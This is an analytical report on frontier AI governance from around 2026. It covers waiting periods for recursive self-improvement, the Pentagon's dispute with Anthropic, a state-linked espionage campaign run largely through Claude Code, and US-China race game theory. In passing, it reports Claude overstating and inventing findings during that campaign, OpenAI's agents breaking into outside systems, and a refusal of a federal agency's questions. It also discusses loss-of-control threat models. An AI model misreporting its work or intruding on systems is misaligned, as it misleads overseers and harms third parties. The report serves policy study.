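- Models above a given level of capability must meet matching safety and security standards. The authorities can block the training or deployment of those that do not.

Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but preferred standards tied to capability. He also wanted to let US states pass stricter rules in most areas, and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the law.

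The waiting period addresses what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which then build better ones still. Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. Suppose a developer needs *b* days to build each new model with the help of the last, and must wait *w* days before using the new model for that work. It then completes 365/(*b* + *w*) rounds a year:

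| Days to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

If AI cut the building time from 120 days to 5, a developer with no waiting period would complete 24 times as many rounds. With a 90-day wait per round both before and after that change, it would complete only about twice as many. The rule therefore slows a developer relatively little while people do most of the work, and much more once AI does it. This calculation assumes that all work on the next model stops during the wait. A developer could keep using older models, so the slowdown would be smaller. It could also split one large improvement into several small ones that were not "significant" individually, unless the agency counted them together.

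Anthropic is trying a 14-day pause on its own models that advance the frontier. Safety and security research is exempt, but the company decides which projects count as safety research. Many projects could count as either safety or capabilities research, since making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

### Altman and Brockman's limits

Altman and Brockman's statement, also published on 30 November, has a different emphasis. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises its two principles. The first is that there should be limits, which can change over time, on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The second is that developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main test for the first threshold should be whether people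 can still monitor what a model is doing. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that common standards are meant to keep careful developers from losing out to others.

OpenAI proposed to measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity differently. Differences in how models divide text into tokens are enough to make their scores misleading to compare. Suppose two models each give the same passage a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their perplexities are 10 and about 4.6, although they predict it equally well.

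This problem has technical solutions, such as measuring perplexity per character of text. What a model learns after pretraining is harder to capture, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at cyberattacks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, and those tests would have to detect such gains.

The company also decided to publish its perplexity over time, although this data is commercially sensitive. Publishing it makes the company's progress easier to follow, but rivals can also see how close they are. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing this can lead teams to cut safety further.

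UA.News notes that OpenAI explained neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. On those points the five attempts differ greatly:

| Attempt | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens to a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, by August | Nobody, as it is a request to the US government | Nobody | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Companies that volunteer, so far Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators whom the company admits | Bad publicity at most |
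| White House Accord, September | Six signatories, by a voluntary promise | An outside auditor, a board committee and an official whom Trump was to name | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's five principles, November | Companies at or near the frontier, if Congress passes a law | Government agencies, licensed auditors and embedded evaluators | The authorities can stop training, internal use or release |
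| Altman and Brockman's statement, November | All frontier developers, if they adopt common standards | Not specified | Not specified |

Only Amodei's principles include a way to stop an unwilling company, and they have no force until Congress acts. None of the five can bind a developer outside the United States unless that developer's government cooperates.

### Whether the rules would favour the leading companies

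Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules of its own industry to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made this charge in 2025. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but that all three of his original steps would benefit Anthropic. The company wants the government to require the tests and audits it already carries out. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture usually happens over many years and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and are largely wary of the industry.

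Tabarrok's reply makes capture seem less likely, but a rule can also favour large companies unintentionally. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns $500 million. Amodei's principles reduce this problem by covering only companies at or near the frontier, which already spend heavily on computing. But a challenger would face the full cost just as it caught up. Lower fees for smaller companies, or publicly funded audits, would help challengers without weakening the tests.

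The waiting period could favour followers. It applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. If the agency compared each new model with the best in the industry, only a company advancing the frontier would have to wait, and a company six months behind could use that time to catch up. If it compared each model with the developer's own previous one, followers would have to wait too, and the leader would keep its advantage.

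### Whether pacing is too weak

Many people in the AI safety community want far more than Amodei proposed. On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 protesters outside its office demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Amodei's reasoning supports part of their complaint. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. A six-week delay is about 6 to 12 per cent of that time. The delay is therefore justified largely as an example to rivals, who had not followed it by the time Anthropic announced the delay.

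thezvi worries that the proposed law could be weak as well. A company could write risk assessments that satisfy it without taking them seriously. According to thezvi, Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's SB 53 and a separate safety policy of its own. Independent audits would help only if auditors could reject a poor assessment and the authorities acted on their findings. This is a good argument for the power to block a model, which matters more than the length of any report.

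Amodei considers a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. thezvi points out that the first reason counts against a pause by American companies alone, but not against one that includes China. Amodei has not said whether he would support a pause that bound everyone. If he would, he and the protesters disagree mainly about whether such an agreement is possible. Otherwise, their disagreement comes from his belief that companies can build advanced AI safely, which thezvi thinks the essay does not adequately explain.

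### Who should set the pace

Karpf mainly objects to AI companies deciding how fast AI develops, however good their intentions. Several researchers made similar comments when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how the company had made it. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for clear, enforceable, government-led rules and argued that slowing down was not the point.

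Amodei largely agrees, at least in writing. His second essay says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and the law he proposes would let officials overrule Anthropic. Karpf was responding to the September essay, so his claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself fits the later proposal less well. Karpf has a stronger case on who shapes the law. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's senior lobbyists promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. The following month, Amodei publicly expressed a preference for letting states go further.

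Governments can act without a bill that AI companies helped to write. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm their products cause. That would put pressure on every company under the agency's jurisdiction, including those that refuse embedded evaluators. But it would mostly take effect after someone had been hurt, while the power to stop a training run or a release is meant to prevent harm.

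## Governments as users: an espionage campaign and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The law Amodei proposes would let governments stop dangerous work at AI companies. But governments also want frontier models for spying and war, and like companies, they can benefit while others bear the harm. Anthropic has dealt with two such users. It cut off a group of hackers that it believes worked for the Chinese state, and the US Department of Defense penalised it for refusing to allow two uses of its model.

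### The campaign Anthropic named GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' systems. It named the group GTG-1002 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) reported that the group went after about 30 targets with very little human involvement. The targets included technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), and Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored.

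Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from surveying the targets to preparing stolen data for removal. That would leave 10 to 20 per cent for people, so a team of ten could do the work of 50 to 100 if the model worked as well as they did. In practice, it often worked less well. Anthropic reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, and that only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

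Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders recognise the same attackers elsewhere. Without these, outsiders could not check the attribution to China. They also could not check the 80 to 90 per cent figure, which comes from records only Anthropic holds. The company also had an interest in presenting its model as powerful and its monitoring as effective. Still, few companies would advertise that spies had used their product, so the basic account is more credible than the figure.

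A state that spies in this way keeps the intelligence, while its targets pay to repair their systems and other people lose control of their data. Suppose an operation yields intelligence worth 10 and causes 50 worth of harm to others. A company that bore 20 per cent of that harm would gain nothing overall. Victims can rarely prove who attacked them or sue a foreign state, so a spy agency might bear only 2 per cent and gain 9 overall. If the victims belong to a rival country, the agency may even count some of the damage as a benefit.

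The operation also sets a precedent. Other hackers learn that the method works, and other governments have less reason to refrain from it.

### What had changed by September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found that the method the company had documented in November 2025 had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available software now reproduces much of that method. CyberScoop's summary was that state hackers had lost the skill advantage they once had over lone criminals. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen, but Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) noted that they often supervised the operations rather than carrying them out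 themselves. The spread doesn't prove that other attackers learned the method from GTG-1002, since they may have found it independently as models improved.

One of the new cases matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone makers. It used AI to rebuild its tools when security products detected them, so defenders gained less from each improvement in detection.

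Many of the people harmed had nothing to do with the war in Ukraine. The hackers collected data from hotel guests through compromised WiFi suppliers and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Outsiders can check more of this case than of GTG-1002, because Anthropic published technical traces and Microsoft had already described the hotel attacks in July.

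According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the cases also included state surveillance and weapons software, and some had ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like. They also exclude every operation the company did not detect.

Anthropic could act against these users because it offered them only hosted access. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. But a ban does not recover data that a spy has already taken, or stop someone who uses a legitimate customer's account. In one of the criminal cases, an attacker worked for about three weeks with an access key stolen from another organisation. A state that loses its account can also switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

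### What the Pentagon demanded

Anthropic had far less control over the US military's use of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies began using the model in 2024, and in March 2025 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began using a special version, Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) established that Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude Gov, alter the model once it is in use, or shut it down. The company's limits on military use therefore exist only in contracts. In this respect Claude Gov resembles an open-weight model, except that its users are vetted government staff and contractors.

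Those contracts already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, among other uses. They prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. At first, the department did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

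That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to comply. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

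### The penalty

The government did not simply take its business elsewhere. It imposed four measures, which have fared differently in court:

| Measure | Effect on Anthropic | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | All federal agencies must stop using its products, some after a six-month transition | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Military contractors may do no business with it, even outside defence | Ruled unlawful in August |
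| Designation under a 2010 defence procurement law, 3 March | It may not supply the military's national security systems | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 3 March | It may not supply the department, directly or through contractors | Upheld in September, with a request for rehearing pending |

Hegseth's order was the most threatening because it reached customers who had no part in the dispute. More than 100 businesses told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. The company told the court that full enforcement of the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times what the $200 million agreement could bring in each year. The estimate is Anthropic's own and served its lawsuit, but it still shows that a state can threaten much more of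 a supplier's revenue than the state itself provides, if other companies must choose between the state and the supplier.

### Two courts, two laws

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a hidden way into Claude, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings people cannot inspect.

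The government's conduct also made its fears hard to believe. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Officials were also discussing how to use Claude Mythos Preview.

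Lin accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes, but she objected to it punishing a company for its views and cutting off the company's unrelated business.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law on 25 September. It voted two to one to uphold the ban on Anthropic's products in work for the department. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority therefore did not need to find Anthropic hostile, and it did not dispute the California court's conclusion that Anthropic was not.

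The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether the department's concern was reasonable. The government had told the court that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at a federal agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a potential military operation would violate its terms. The government feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle.

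This evidence looks weaker given the California court's findings. The agency appears to have been the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. In California the government also cited an Anthropic executive who questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei had told the department before the penalties that the company did not object. Neither episode shows Claude Gov failing in combat. The majority's concern still has some merit, because training can make a model refuse in situations that nobody thought to test.

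Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quoted her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". If a supplier can be labeled a security risk for openly stating its limits, other developers have a reason not to state any.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the full court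 will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample for such a forecast.

### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's strongest argument is that an elected president and Congress, along with the courts, decide what the armed forces may do, and nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. If each supplier added its own conditions, officers would have to follow different rules for every product, and new management at a company could change them.

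According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. An exception would have given the military more freedom than the contract did, but a commander with minutes to act could not rely on the company to answer in time.

Michael made a broader claim on CNBC on 20 November, where Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic would not allow "battlefield management applications" or weapons development. A ban that wide would make Claude useless to many arms makers. However, the court record describes a narrower dispute, in which Anthropic had dropped all but two of its restrictions.

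Anthropic agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but gave two reasons for its limits. It had concluded from its tests that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons that act without human supervision. It also argued that surveillance law predates AI, which can combine information on a scale that legislators never considered. A use can therefore be lawful only because nobody has yet decided whether to forbid it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

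The two limits require different kinds of judgement. A developer knows more than a general about how its model fails, so its advice on autonomous weapons deserves considerable weight, at least until the military's own tests show that the model is reliable. Anthropic has no comparable expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should permit. But officials have a conflict of interest, because surveillance can help them stay in power, so citizens may want someone outside the government to be able to refuse to help with it.

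The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the limits would have little effect on it now, and the dispute is about who may change the rules later, which is why neither side could easily compromise.

### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break on 27 February. Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He had not negotiated the agreement, and he was criticising a competitor that had just won business Anthropic had lost.

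OpenAI later described limits much like those Anthropic had defended. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions. If this description is accurate, the Pentagon agreed to such limits with OpenAI after punishing Anthropic for requesting them.

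The agreements may differ in ways that such a short summary doesn't show. A ban on "mass domestic surveillance" adds nothing if it covers only surveillance that is already illegal. The agreements may also differ in whether the company or the department decides that a use violates a limit, and in whether the company can act on a violation. OpenAI wrote that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". That wording is compatible with a limit that the government interprets for itself.

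Some employees of Anthropic's rivals thought the limits were worth defending. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists OpenAI and Google employees, along with retired senior military officers, among those who filed arguments supporting Anthropic. The employees wrote in a personal capacity, so they did not commit their companies to refusing the same uses.

### Whether one supplier's refusal can hold

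The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for its refusal and turned to other suppliers, but replacing Claude took months. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the move was nearly complete for classified work by 11 September. A developer whose model nobody else can match may therefore keep some bargaining power, but only until the customer has switched to a substitute.

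A penalty also affects what the next supplier does. As with the publication of weights, a single willing company is enough. Suppose four other companies could do the work, and each would independently refuse the disputed uses with probability 0.7 if it risked losing only the contract. The government would find at least one willing supplier 76 per cent of the time. If the penalty against Anthropic lowered each company's probability of refusing to 0.3, that figure would rise to more than 99 per cent.

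Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic withstood the pressure. It was already large, the court had blocked three of the four measures since March, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported that the company's stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion. A start-up that sold mainly to defence contractors might not have survived the month before that injunction.

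Anthropic could challenge the government in court and partly win. The targets of GTG-1002, like other victims of foreign spies, have no such remedy, and neither do people abroad whom an autonomous weapon might kill. For them, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few restraints available. But a refusal can't protect them much while other suppliers will provide the same capability, which is also what makes the refusal tolerable for the military.

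Congress could remove this weakness by prohibiting the two uses or setting conditions for them. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then have the same limits whichever company signed it, and the Pentagon would gain nothing by replacing a supplier that insisted on them. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Officials who expect rival states to build autonomous weapons would probably resist it. Enforcement would fall to the courts, Congress and the government's own inspectors, because a supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model cannot report violations.

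## The United States and China

OpenAI and Anthropic can at least ask their own government for rules that bind both of them. No higher authority can bind the United States and China, so each would have to slow down alone or trust the other to slow down too. Officials in both countries say that AI could escape human control, and in November 2026 their presidents promised to work on the danger together, but neither government has offered to slow down first.

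### The reasons each government gives

President Trump is reluctant to add new AI guardrails, mainly because he wants to preserve the American lead. He gave this reason when he hosted Xi Jinping in Washington in September, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", though he concedes that the technology has "some bad elements".

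Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China, speaks more often about the risks. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that he said in September that a hotline should help the two countries deal with dangers such as runaway AI agents. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 20 November he also described a technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead helps if defenders get better tools before attackers do, but it does not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model. His argument therefore supports faster defensive work more than faster development in general.

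On 15 September, three days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, China's Foreign Ministry responded to what it called "recent remarks by some in the US AI industry". According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, agreed that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards against loss of control. He added that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own" and wanted the United Nations to take the main role. This position gives China a diplomatic reason not to slow down alone, since a worldwide framework would take years to negotiate. Guo did not mention another reason, which is that China trails the United States and would still be behind if both countries paused for a year.

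Each government also describes the other country's models as a threat. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reported that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger Chinese infrastructure. Bessent makes a similar complaint about Chinese models, and both men may be right.

### What each state does

| Area | United States | China |
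|---|---|---|
| Chips | Limits what China can buy and, since November, what it can rent abroad | Orders few of the American chips on offer and builds its own |
| Model releases | The leading companies mostly offer hosted access | Leading developers often publish weights, though DeepSeek has set conditions |
| Domestic rules | A voluntary accord with six companies, and laws in some states | Rules for AI agents, with a mandatory national standard in preparation |

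The US government restricts China's computing power far more tightly than it restricts its own AI companies. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced one Chinese customers can buy with a licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits further, including on data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. Four days later Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) also quotes him acknowledging the drawback: "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind.

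China has more national rules for AI than the United States does. A Chinese policy issued in May requires developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Regulators are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world. China relies on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside tests, and has not proposed embedded evaluators.

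On 14 September, TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), prepared under the guidance of the internet regulator. The preface warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that the speed and direction of this improvement might exceed what people can predict and control. Amodei's proposed waiting period addresses a similar danger. However, the framework's principles put innovation and development first, and it recommends safeguards without ordering anyone to slow down.

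OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* explains that China's framework recommends that each AI agent have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, that a person approve risky operations, and that the operator cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it. The article says the framework also lists supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI, although Washington defends such controls as protection.

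China regulated AI agents without waiting for the United Nations, so its officials clearly think a country can do something useful alone. These rules do little to weaken its position in the AI race, because a developer that keeps its agents under control also has a better product. None of the measures in either country limits how capable a model a company may train.

### A game between a leader and a follower

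*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-player game to examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. Most of the team works at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two members belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

Each state chooses to race or to pause. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance that its system escapes control. A state that pauses makes its system fully safe and can still finish first, so "pausing" in this game is milder than giving up. The result depends on four quantities:

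- The capability gap is the size of the leader's advantage, with 0 meaning that the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where it gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control falls on both states. A cost of 2 means that a disaster would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good.
- Technological uncertainty stands for doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas it works like luck, because more of it makes a lead or a shortcut count for less.

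Four outcomes are possible. Both states pause if each considers a disaster bad enough, and both race if each fears defeat more. If their fears are more evenly balanced, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other enough to start one, a situation called an assurance game. The leader may also pause because it expects to win anyway, while the trailing state speeds up to overtake it.

If both states do the same thing, the leader finishes first with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap and σ the uncertainty. The trailing state answers a pause with a pause if the cost of losing control, *C*, satisfies

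*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *P* − 1

Here *W* is the winner's advantage. Since *P* grows with the leader's advantage, a state that is further behind must fear disaster more before it will pause.

Suppose the capability gap is 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.1, the winner takes the whole prize, worth 1, and a disaster has a payoff of −2. If both states pause, the trailing state has a 12 per cent chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.12 to it. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's effective capability. If only the trailing state races, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and its chance of winning rises to 38 per cent. However, 15 per cent of these victories end in disaster, so each is worth 0.55 on average (0.85 minus 15 per cent of 2). Racing is therefore worth about 0.21 to the trailing state, so it races, while the leader still does better to pause.

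Now suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 5. A victory by racing is then worth only 0.10, so the sprint is worth less than 0.04. The trailing state now pauses along with the leader, although neither the gap nor the technology has changed. If only the leader comes to believe that the loss would be 5, the trailing state keeps racing.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, though they accept that there is currently limited room for a moratorium. Their evidence is largely Western polls, open letters signed mostly by Western researchers, and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. It is weak evidence of what China's leaders think, and their view would matter most if China is behind. The warning in the preface to China's new framework is better evidence of their view, but a government gives up nothing by issuing such a warning.

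Tan is more pessimistic, arguing that even a "warning shot", a disaster too small to end civilisation, would not deter racing, because the winner would still take everything. The events of 2026 partly support both views. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, the two governments began talking about AI incidents, but neither ordered its companies to slow down.

### Slowing down behind export controls

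Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead suggests a combined policy, in which the United States slows its own companies while tighter export controls keep China from catching up. In the game, export controls widen the gap. With the other quantities at their starting values and a disaster cost of 2, the formulas give these results:

| Leader's advantage | Outcome | Chance that the trailing state finishes first | Risk of disaster |
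|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both would pause if they trusted each other | 50% | 0% if both pause, 15% if both race |
| 0.1 | Both race | 27% | 15% |
| 0.2 | The leader pauses and the trailing state races | 38% | 6% |
| 0.3 | The leader pauses and the trailing state races | 18% | 3% |

A moderate lead is the worst position. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 and pauses alone, the trailing state sprints and ends up 0.05 in front, so the leader keeps racing. The trailing state would race whatever the leader did. Both therefore race at any gap between about 0.03 and 0.17. Controls that widen the gap from 0 to 0.1 rule out a joint pause without making it worthwhile for the leader to pause alone. Widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 does make that worthwhile and cuts the risk by more than half.

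The argument that a larger lead gives more time depends on this second step, and there is some sign of it in politics. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports a related explanation for the modest results so far from Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks China is behind but still close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this has a reason to hurry and little reason to accept limits.

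Others expect controls to make the rival hurry, and the game also supports this view. For a state to join a pause, the loss from a disaster must be at least 1.6 if the state is level with its rival, and at least 3.6 if it trails by 0.2. China's drive to build its own chips fits this pattern, although it would probably want an independent supply anyway. The controls do not appear to have made the Chinese government indifferent to safety, since it issued new rules on agents while they were in force.

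A wider gap thus makes the trailing state more willing to race but less able to win. In the game, the second effect is stronger once the leader is far enough ahead to pause. Nobody knows where the real gap lies on this scale, because estimates of the American lead in months cannot be converted into values like 0.1 or 0.2. Export controls could therefore be making matters better or worse. The game also leaves out misuse. If the trailing country's companies publish model weights to win customers, attackers everywhere benefit long before anyone builds superintelligence.

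The United States could also offer China something for pausing. With a gap of 0.2 and a disaster cost of 2, both states pause if the loser keeps at least 35 per cent of the value of winning. A credible promise to share medical discoveries, or access to the finished system, might achieve this. But Trump has said he does not want to share the American lead, so his policy widens the gap and keeps the prize as large as possible. In the game, both states would then pause only if China came to fear a disaster much more.

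### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build frontier AI would make a government less secure, even though security is usually why it races. They warn that a rival might attack first, that haste makes loss of control more likely, and that a successful project would concentrate so much power in a few hands that it could undermine the democracy it was meant to protect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for countries to cooperate on safety research and for the public to debate the risks.

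If China would build superintelligence anyway, these dangers would remain, and American restraint might only change who owns the technology. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that a rival is substantially less likely to race if its opponent holds back. They considered racing worthwhile only against an opponent that also races. They also doubted that China was in such a race, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between countries, and many leading models had open weights.

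Their evidence was reasonable in July 2025 but has weakened since. Roussel and colleagues, who include Dung, note that the head of Alibaba later announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. DeepSeek may now withhold its strongest models, though for safety reasons. These are company decisions and still do not show that the Chinese state has a crash programme, but they make it harder for an American official to assume that it has none.

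In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutually assured destruction between nuclear powers. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, rivals that felt threatened would sabotage its project, first through cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. The plan is attractive because it does not require states to trust each other. The three also fear that without some such restraint, officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

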